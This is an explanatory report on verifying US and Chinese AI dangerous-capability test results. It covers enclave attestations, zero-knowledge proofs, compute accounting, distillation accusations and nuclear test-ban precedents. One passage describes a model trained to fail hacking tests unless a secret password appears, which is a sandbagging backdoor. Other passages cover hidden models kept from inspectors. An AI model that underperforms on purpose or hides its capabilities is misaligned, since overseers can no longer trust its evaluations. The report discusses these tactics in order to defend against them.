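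The developer could protect its secrets by lending the visitors monitored laptops or by using a "clean room", an isolated workspace for studying confidential files. Companies use clean rooms in merger talks.

Visitors would have to trust the developer's computers. The developer could label a screen with the new model's name but connect it to an older model. If the visitors brought their own equipment, the developer would fear that it was copying the weights. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. American export controls may also restrict what foreign visitors can see.

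### A neutral tester

Washington and Beijing could ask a team from a third country, such as Switzerland, to test both countries' models. Both developers would give the team the same level of access. The team would run the same 40 tasks on each model, try equally hard to bring out its abilities, and report either the scores or only whether the model crossed the danger threshold. The results would be comparable, and neither country would see the transcripts from the other's model.

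Finding a team that both governments trusted would be hard. The government institutes with experience of joint testing belong to a network that includes the United States but not China. Many independent experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead inspectors from holding a direct stake in a company they inspect and from being paid according to the result.

One recommendation for the most demanding inspections is to use several independently selected teams. The United States and China could each choose one. If both teams reported a score of 14 out of 40, it could be wrong only if both were mistaken or dishonest, or if the developer had given both the wrong model.

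A team that kept copies of the weights would become a target for spies, so it would be safer to test each model at its developer's site. Even then, team members could carry ideas between the two countries' laboratories.

### Protected chips

A protected chip could do much of a neutral tester's job. It creates an enclave, a sealed section of a computer with encrypted memory, where the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what happens. The chip also holds a secret key that it uses to sign attestations, which are statements about the program it ran.

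The method relies on cryptographic fingerprints, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The enclave starts a program that both sides have inspected. It creates a public key for encrypting files and a private key for decrypting them, which never leaves the enclave.
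2. The chip signs an attestation that identifies the program and the public key. Both sides check it.
3. The developer encrypts its weights and sends them to the enclave. The testers do the same with their tasks and scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single score.
5. The chip signs a second attestation, which links the score to the fingerprints of the weights, tasks and scoring code. The enclave publishes the attestation.

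The testers never see the weights or reveal their tasks to the developer. The developer can't change the score or report a score from a different model under the same fingerprint. But an attestation can't show that the tasks were a good test of the threat or that the elicitation was strong.

The prototype tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced only 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU.

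Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%. A loss of that size could put a model below the threshold in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Most of the extra cost came from running the enclave on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using protected GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as normal use. Nvidia's H100 GPU has this protection, but in 2025 it could not yet extend one enclave across several GPUs, which larger models need. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected H100s with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

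A hacking test would be harder to run than the prototype's three tests, which only asked the model for text. The practice computers would have to be inside the enclave with the model, or the model would have to communicate with computers outside it during the test.

### Who makes the chips

Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves and name Intel, AMD and Nvidia among the alternatives. All four companies are American. Song points out that relying on an attestation means trusting the chip maker's keys and built-in software instead of the AI developer. Chinese officials would have to believe that the US government had not persuaded the company to sign a false statement. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip's attestation for a Chinese model.

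Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from several makers, so that each side can decide which attestation to believe. For the United States and China, this would mean using an American chip and a Chinese one. An American developer would then have to load its weights onto a Chinese chip to convince Beijing that its score was real. A flaw in either chip could leak the weights or the tasks.

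The computer's location also matters because physical access makes an attack easier. In an American data centre, the developer could try to extract the signing key and forge attestations, while in China, government engineers could try to extract the weights. The two countries could put the computer in a third country and guard it together, but they would still have to trust its chips. Researchers have already broken some protected chips, sometimes through side channels (indirect signals such as timing).

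For their most demanding inspections, Brundage and colleagues propose taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Chinese engineers could choose ten chips at random from a shipment, dismantle nine and use the tenth for the test. They might find an added circuit, but they could not tell whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the signing key.

The software raises similar concerns. Bucknall and colleagues think verification is a promising subject for joint research between rivals, but they warn that one side could hide a backdoor in anything the two build together.

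### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer computes the proof, and anyone can check it on their own computer.

These proofs work because random checks can expose a false calculation. Suppose someone claims that two long formulas in x are always equal. If the formulas are different and the highest power in either is x¹⁰⁰, they can agree for at most 100 values of x. A checker who picks x at random from a billion possibilities therefore has at most a one in ten million chance of missing the error. The developer turns the model's calculations into formulas of this kind, commits to them before it knows the random values, and uses random numbers to hide the weights.

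*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model testing. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test and attaches a proof to each output. The developer can combine these into a single proof of the overall score without revealing the individual answers. Anyone who later doubts which model is in use can challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the same weights.

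The method was far too slow for frontier models. The language model that South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 weights, yet the proof for each token took 46 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system for larger models, needed 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds because it checks only a random path through the model. But each check reveals the weights along that path, so the method doesn't suit a government that wants to keep its weights secret.

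Proofs became much faster in 2026. Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built FlashProve, which can prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that creating the fingerprint takes 39 minutes and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Proving a reply takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

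Two other systems, Song's FlashProve-Next and one that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, appeared the same month. For each source, the table gives the largest language model with a reported full proof time.

| System | Weights in the model | Proof time on one machine | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |
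| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per proof | Intended, but not yet proved for this version |

FlashProve is fast, but it isn't ready for a hacking test. Solberg, whose system competes with it, notes that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or several hundred words, and a single hacking attempt can be much longer. By default, each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code match exactly.

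Sable can prove 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. If a model made ten attempts of that length at each of 40 tasks, one GPU could prove all 400 in about 44 hours. This would cost roughly $110 at the prices Solberg used. But the proofs gradually reveal information about the weights, and he estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models, which Chinese officials could already test for themselves.

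FlashProve and Sable also prove the output of a modified copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's copy of its 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The effect on test scores can still be small, as copies of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

The difference between a model and its whole-number copy matters more when checking which model is in everyday use. Song argues that an honest company might be unable to prove that a reply is real, because the copy can give a different answer from the model customers use. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the original calculation. But at its default settings, a company could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof take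 about 6.6 times as much work.

These proofs also cover only the model's part of a hacking test. A proof can show that the model produced a command after receiving a certain message from a practice computer, but not that the computer sent that message. The two countries would need another way to check the practice computers, such as running them in an enclave.

### A joint test from start to finish

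Suppose the United States and China use these tools to test the unreleased American model. They first agree on the scoring code, the software tools the model can use and the number of attempts. Chinese specialists write 40 tasks in secret and publish a fingerprint of them, so they can't replace the tasks later. The American developer then publishes a fingerprint of its model before the enclave receives the tasks, so the developer can't train the model on them.

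Both sides send their encrypted files to an enclave in a third country. The enclave runs the model on China's tasks and releases the score with an attestation. If Chinese officials trust the chip, they now know that the model with the published fingerprint completed 14 of their tasks.

The developer might fear that the Chinese scoring code could leak the weights, for example by reading part of the model and reporting a false score that encoded it. Both sides would inspect the code to prevent this, and the small size of the output also limits how much could leak. A score from 0 to 40 has 41 possible values, so it can carry less than six bits. A model with 400 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits. Reporting success or failure on each of the 40 tasks would raise the limit to only 40 bits.

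Full transcripts could carry far more information, so the developer would probably refuse to release them. But testers need transcripts to find broken tasks, as the joint exercise by government institutes showed. The two sides could reduce this problem by first running the 40 tasks in the enclave on an open-weight model and reading those transcripts together.

A developer could train the model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password, and a matching fingerprint would not reveal this. The attestation would be correct, but the score would be much too low. The agreed program could guard against this by briefly fine-tuning the model on similar tasks before the test, though this would need more memory and computing power.

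After the release, Chinese officials could spot-check the model by sending it ordinary requests and asking the developer to show, with an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, that the replies came from weights with the published fingerprint. If the developer secretly used another model for a share f of its replies, k random checks would detect this with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If f were 10%, 20 checks would detect the substitution 88% of the time and 44 checks 99% of the time. If f were 1%, reaching 99% would take about 460 checks.

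Before the release, Chinese officials would have to make spot checks inside the company, where staff would be using the model, because there would be no public service to check.

Another problem is that developers often update their models, and every update changes the fingerprint. The new fingerprint would not show whether the developer had corrected a minor fault or trained the model to hack, so the two governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

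### Models that nobody declares

The joint test covers only the model that the developer declares. The United States could keep a stronger model secret while Chinese officials received a genuine score, a valid attestation and matching spot checks for the declared one. Better chips and faster proofs cannot solve this problem, because the hidden model has no published fingerprint to check.

Building and running a model takes computing power, so inspectors could look for signs of a hidden model in how a developer uses its chips. Barnett and Scher note that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, although this could change. With compute accounting, a developer records what its chips do, and inspectors compare the records with the models it has declared.

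For example, a data centre with 20,000 chips has 600,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for only 570,000 of them, the missing 5% might be due to repairs and idle time. But the same gap every month would add up to 360,000 chip-days over a year. If training the declared model took 300,000, that would be enough to train a similar model in secret. Inspectors would therefore need precise records over a long period.

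Inspectors would have trouble detecting a small change to a declared model. A military could fine-tune a copy for hacking with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a new model. It could also use a data centre missing from the official list. Satellite images or electricity records might reveal a large data centre, but they would not show what its chips were computing.

Reliable compute accounting doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues call it technically challenging and expect that inspectors doing less thorough inspections will have to take a company's word about its computing. Barnett and Scher treat monitoring known computing power as an unsolved research problem.

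### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an inspection can provide. In January 2026 they estimated the costs and dates, and they stress that both estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What inspectors do | What they could still miss | Cost | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Query one system for several weeks and read some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate deception | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
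| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating company tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and computing records | Tampering with the monitoring system; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Check continuously for deception, including through surprise visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

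The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that major investment begins soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Remote testing of one American model would give Chinese officials roughly level 1. At that level, inspectors mostly accept what the company tells them, which is a poor fit for two governments that suspect each other of lying. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would deceive its inspectors whenever it could. Brundage and colleagues therefore think US-China cooperation on safety standards may need level 4, which they call "treaty-grade".

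At level 4, several independent teams would have full access to the company's staff and could inspect its buildings at short notice. The company would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and inspectors would check its chips for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Other specialists would try to defeat the checks to find their weaknesses.

Inspectors at level 4 could also examine the model's weights and training data. An exchange meant to keep weights secret could not give Chinese inspectors that access directly, so they would have to examine the weights through an enclave or rely on a neutral team.

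The estimated cost of level 4 is small for either government. It would be much harder for each government to let inspectors acting for the other make surprise visits to laboratories in its country.

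## What an exchange could give away

Chinese officials who checked an American result thoroughly would learn more than whether it was true. They might learn how to make Chinese models stronger or Chinese cyberattacks easier, and American officials could gain in the same way from checking a Chinese result. Guest and Williams distinguish between two kinds of loss. Proliferation spreads knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, while capabilities disclosure spreads knowledge of how strong a country's systems are. An exchange of results is meant to disclose capabilities, but it could disclose more than either government intended and could also cause proliferation.

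### Tasks, methods and scores

Test tasks can also be used to train models. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards each success. Capture-the-flag tasks suit this method because a program can automatically check whether the model found the flag. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, warns that a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could also help train that ability.

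Forty tasks would give a rival little to train on. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), laboratories that copy a model's abilities sometimes use the model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A program that automatically built new practice computers would therefore be much more useful to a rival than the 40 tasks.

Elicitation methods can help a rival without any further model training. Suppose American testers raised their model's score from 8 tasks to 14 by organising its work in a new way. If they described the method, Chinese developers could try it the same day, and so could Chinese military hackers. The instruction to "think step by step" spread this way, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it is now built into the instructions of some reasoning models. A method that exploits one model's quirks would be less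 useful to anyone else.

A high score proves that a capability is possible, even though it doesn't reveal the method. For example, a Chinese laboratory might be considering a project that would cost $100 million and be worth $400 million if it worked. If the director thinks it has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is $80 million, and she turns it down. If an American result raises her estimate to 60%, the expected value becomes $240 million, and she funds it. Even without a score, a rival may guess that capabilities have improved. Guest and Williams point out that a developer that suddenly tightens its safety measures may reveal a jump in its models' capabilities.

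Task-by-task results would also show where a country's tools are strong and where they are weak. If 11 of the 14 successful break-ins were against one type of software and none were against another, Chinese officials would know which systems to protect first and where American tools were weak. Guest and Williams give the example of a country known to be superior in AI-assisted cyber defence. Its rivals might invest in more sophisticated attacks, or look for ways to compete that did not depend on hacking.

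The test itself can also give away sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues observe that testers may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI could do to it. A realistic practice version of an American power company's network could show a rival how the real one works.

### Query access and the distillation dispute

Query access allows distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

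On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

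In September the U.S. government accused six companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In November the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms were helping to supply training data.

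Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' accusations as groundless. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not answer the claims about particular companies.

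The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports American controls on chip exports and argues that those companies' progress should not count as evidence against them. Some dates in the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a Chinese model improved.

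But neither government disputes that distillation works, and a dangerous-capability evaluation would give a rival outputs it could train on. Suppose Chinese testers gave an American model ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and each attempt took 50 exchanges. They would collect 20,000 exchanges, about 13% of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and 0.15% of the number it attributed to MiniMax. That is little data for training a general model, but all of it would concern hacking. Chinese testers might also see the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct.

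How much official access would give away depends on what Chinese companies can already use. If the accusations are true, these companies can query released American models through fraudulent accounts, so official access to those models would add little. Access to an unreleased model, or to one with its safeguards turned off, would give them something new.

Defences against distillation can also spoil a test. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. If a company did this to Chinese testers, the testers would measure a weaker model than the real one. A government that granted query access would have to promise not to use one of the defences its own agencies recommend.

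The dispute has also made query access harder to defend politically. Before the September talks, Washington wanted to raise distillation with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). After the talks opened, consultant George Chen told Lim and Kok (2026) that he expected such sensitive subjects to wait for later meetings (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

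### Rating the disclosures

The table rates each kind of disclosure by how much it could leak through each route. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases above, and they assume that the model did well on the test.

| Disclosure | Training tasks | Elicitation methods | Proof of possibility | Strengths and weaknesses | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tested risks | None | None | Low | Low | None |
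| Test procedures | Low | High | Low | Low | None |
| Danger threshold | None | None | Low | None | None |
| Yes-or-no answer | None | None | Medium | Low | None |
| Score with error range | None | None | High | Low | None |
| Task-by-task results and transcripts | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Test tasks | High | Low | Low | Medium | None |
| Query access | Low | Medium | High | High | High |

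Transcripts are rated "medium" for distillation because they are model outputs that a developer could train on. They can also show how the testers elicited the model's abilities.

Test procedures can reveal more technical knowledge than scores, although governments may find procedures easier to discuss. A detailed account of elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities, could directly help a rival improve its models in a way that a score of 14 out of 40 could not. The United States and China have talked about exchanging "best practices", which may be no safer to share than results if they include too much technical detail.

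### The rivals-cooperation framework

Bucknall and colleagues developed a more general way to judge what rivals can safely work on together. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, strengthen the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They then rate four areas of safety research against these risks.

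| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Strengthens the rival | Exposes other secrets | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
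| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Evaluations get their worst rating for the risk of exposing secrets, because tests of biological or cyber abilities draw on specialist knowledge. Verification rates better on this risk because it usually confirms a claim that one side has already chosen to make, while an evaluation uncovers something new about a model. Verification still carries some risk, since inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips might also notice weaknesses in its security.

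Because of these ratings, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a harder subject for rivals than verification or protocols. They suggest that joint work on evaluations could avoid sensitive topics and focus on others, such as whether models produce false or biased content. That would make the work safer, but it would not help two governments that want to know about each other's hacking models.

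The framework rates joint research, so it doesn't directly cover a government sending its rival a finished score. But it suggests a sensible first step: the United States and China could jointly develop ways to check scores before either sends one. That would be less risky than designing hacking tests together.

### The dual-use argument

RAND argues that many safety methods are dual-use, meaning they can also make AI systems more capable. The same training that teaches a model to follow its developer's values can teach it to follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. Research on how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers, who have less access to advanced chips.

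Even a pure safety improvement could backfire, because a military that trusts its AI systems more may give them riskier jobs. RAND compares this with permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, but American officials were unwilling to share it with Pakistan because they feared that with better control over its weapons, Pakistan would keep them closer to readiness.

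RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. If China is two to eight months behind, as the 2026 estimates suggest, a leaked method that saved Chinese developers two months could close between a quarter of the gap and all of it. RAND therefore prefers talks about less technical subjects, such as risk management and AI incident reporting.

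Sheehan agrees that there is sometimes a "fine line" between testing for a capability and building it. He suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He adds that the American lead in safety research is not guaranteed, so the United States might benefit from Chinese discoveries too.

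The principle is reasonable, but the two percentages would be hard to measure. Safety has no standard unit. If a technique cuts the share of harmful requests that a model obeys from 8% to 6%, a supporter can call the model 25% safer, while a critic can call the change two percentage points. Small gains in capability are also hard to detect. Testers would need about 9,000 tasks for each version of a model, with separate tasks for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its success rate from 35% to 37%. Small gains also compound, so ten techniques that each made a model 2% more capable would together make it about 22% more capable.

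The sender would also have to predict how the technique would affect the other country's models. American testers could try it first on Chinese models that anyone can download. Chinese testers could not do the same with closed American models, so Beijing would have to rely on Washington's estimate or on tests of Chinese models. Each government would have an incentive to exaggerate the safety benefits of whatever it wanted from the other.

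The comparison works less well for evaluations than for the techniques Sheehan has in mind, because testing a model makes it safer only if someone acts on the result. Suppose a better elicitation method would expose a hidden danger in one Chinese model out of five, and Chinese officials would delay half of the models found to be dangerous. For every ten models, the method would prevent one hasty release, but Chinese developers could use it to get more capability out of all ten.

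An elicitation method might still be worth sharing if it prevented a catastrophic release. When technical talks seem too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing. His comparison doesn't apply to a bare score, because a score contains no technique to adopt. The main risk of sharing a score is what it reveals about the sender's position.

### Could a large lead invite sabotage?

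In the simplest race models, a large known lead calms both sides because the laggard gives up trying to overtake. A real government that was far behind could instead try to slow the leader down, for example by hacking its data centres. Guest and Williams raise a related concern, that rivals may take bolder hostile actions if they are more certain about a country's military AI capabilities.

News of a rival's lead could make sabotage worthwhile. In an invented example, a government would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage. Sabotage would halve the chance of that happening, but retaliation would bring an expected loss of 20. If the government thinks the rival has a 30% chance of gaining the advantage, sabotage reduces the expected loss from that advantage by 15, which is less than the expected loss from retaliation. If a test result raises the estimate to 60%, the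 reduction is 30, and sabotage becomes worthwhile.

A score would help a saboteur choose when to act, but a result such as "38 out of 40" doesn't reveal which data centre holds the model or how to break into it. Inspectors' visits to verify the score could reveal much more, so they may pose a greater sabotage risk than the score itself. American companies already publish many of their models' scores, so sharing a score is most dangerous for an unreleased model whose lead would otherwise have stayed secret.

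Secrecy is also dangerous, because a government that imagines its rival is pulling ahead might attack to prevent it. An honest test result showing a smaller gap would then make sabotage less likely. The United States could also deter an attack by protecting its data centres better and making clear that it would retaliate.

### Ways to give away less

The simplest safeguard is for the two governments to report less precise results, such as only whether a model had reached the danger threshold or which of three broad bands its score fell in. But they would have to limit the number of questions, because a government that could choose its own thresholds could identify an exact score out of 40 with six yes-or-no questions. If the threshold is high, even a single "yes" would show that the capability is possible, which may be all a rival needs to justify funding a similar project.

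Delaying an exchange reduces the value of what leaks. An elicitation method that is six months old may already be public, and a score from a model that has since been released reveals less about the sender's current position. But the delay would also make a warning about a dangerous model arrive too late. The governments could instead share a yes-or-no result before a model's release, the score afterwards, and the test methods once newer ones had replaced them.

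American testers could also withhold the test tasks. Chinese officials would still need to know how hard the 40 tasks were, so the testers could run them on several open-weight models and report those scores too. They could share a few retired tasks as samples. Chinese officials would have to trust both sets of scores unless the two sides ran the test on protected hardware.

Biological risks may need a separate channel. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon involve knowledge that neither government wants to spread, so exchanging transcripts and tasks would be especially dangerous. But the two countries' interests are closer here than on hacking, where both may want capable AI models. Both would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to start a pandemic.

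Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked seven former American officials with experience of US-China talks and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate the feasibility and value of twelve topics for the two governments. Biosecurity controls on models and AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats were among the topics that scored best on the two measures combined. However, the poll was small, and the former officials gave better-than-even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software.

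A small group of biosecurity specialists from each country could run the channel and exchange only threshold answers and descriptions of safeguards. Keeping the channel separate from the cyber talks would also partly protect it from the quarrel over distillation. The specialists would need to report on a fixed schedule, even when they had nothing new. If they met only when one side was worried, a request for a meeting would suggest that a model had become more dangerous.

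## What arms control shows about exchanging measurements

Rival governments have exchanged measurements of secret weapons before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and the two countries later gave each other recordings of missile flights. Other agreements have relied on written declarations, with little or no checking. For AI, the useful points to compare are whether a rival could check the information, how much it revealed about a weapon's design, and whether it changed what anyone did.

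### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield (the energy an explosion releases) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were keeping to the limit.

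American scientists estimated the size of Soviet nuclear explosions from outside the country by measuring the seismic waves they produced. They used the formula M = A + B log q, where M is the strength of the waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from earlier explosions of known yield. Many of those earlier explosions were in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits waves better, so an explosion there produced stronger waves than one of the same size in Nevada. The formula therefore overestimated Soviet yields unless scientists corrected for the difference.

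The error could be large. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe a 1965 American test in Alaska that yielded 80 kilotons, for which the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. Since the formula is logarithmic, half the necessary correction would have lowered the Alaskan estimate to about 155 kilotons, still above the limit.

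Van der Vink and Paine blame the small correction for American accusations in the 1980s of "likely" Soviet violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to account for geology. Analysts working for Congress found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, no more than random error would produce if the Soviet Union was testing up to it. A similar number of American tests appeared to exceed the limit when measured by the same methods.

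Officials also disagreed about what the uncertainty meant. The government rated its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a government that wanted to cheat could not rely on errors in its favour. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) puts the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion being measured as within the legal limit at one in 40, and the chance of this happening with two such explosions at one in 1,600.

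### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear explosions on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, which shortens the cable more quickly, and electrical pulses in the cable measure that rate.

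The administration expected this method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so most measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. But misjudging the distance to the explosion by one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off one nuclear explosion and let the other measure it on site with its own equipment. Several dozen Soviet scientists attended the American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test in Kazakhstan followed on 14 September.

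The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans because their preferred method appeared to show them breaking the treaty. The Washington Post reported that the American cables had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, though American officials insisted that the explosion had been below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, a type of instrument the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. If 140 kilotons was right, the cable readings were 11% to 16% too high, well within their expected error.

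An AI score close to a threshold could cause the same kind of false alarm, since chance alone can push it over. The negotiators of the test ban prepared for this problem by agreeing that one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year would not count as violations. Officials nicknamed this the "whoops" clause. An agreement to exchange AI results would need a similar rule.

The two countries also exchanged information that could improve measurements from a distance, including the yields of five past Soviet tests. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. For four of the recent tests, van der Vink and Paine compared the published yields with estimates from seismic waves recorded in Norway, and the figures agreed to within 30%. Four tests is a small sample, but the result suggests that distant instruments could be as accurate as the cables once scientists had calibrated them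 against explosions of known size.

Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete ban on nuclear tests, consider the cables partly a distraction. A cable can measure only an explosion announced in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests. They argue that officials who opposed a complete ban exaggerated the weakness of seismic methods in order to delay one. Their account is partisan, but some of the administration's actions support it. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal to install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. The US government also refused to publish the yields of the five past Soviet tests, even though Moscow had given permission, so independent scientists could not use them.

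### Ratification and the protection of secrets

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, attributes this to the experiment's success. Improved relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, also made the experiment and the treaty's approval much easier.

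Under a new protocol to the 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, each country could measure the other's explosions on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons. It could also send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. If a country conducted few large tests, the other could measure some of its smaller ones for practice.

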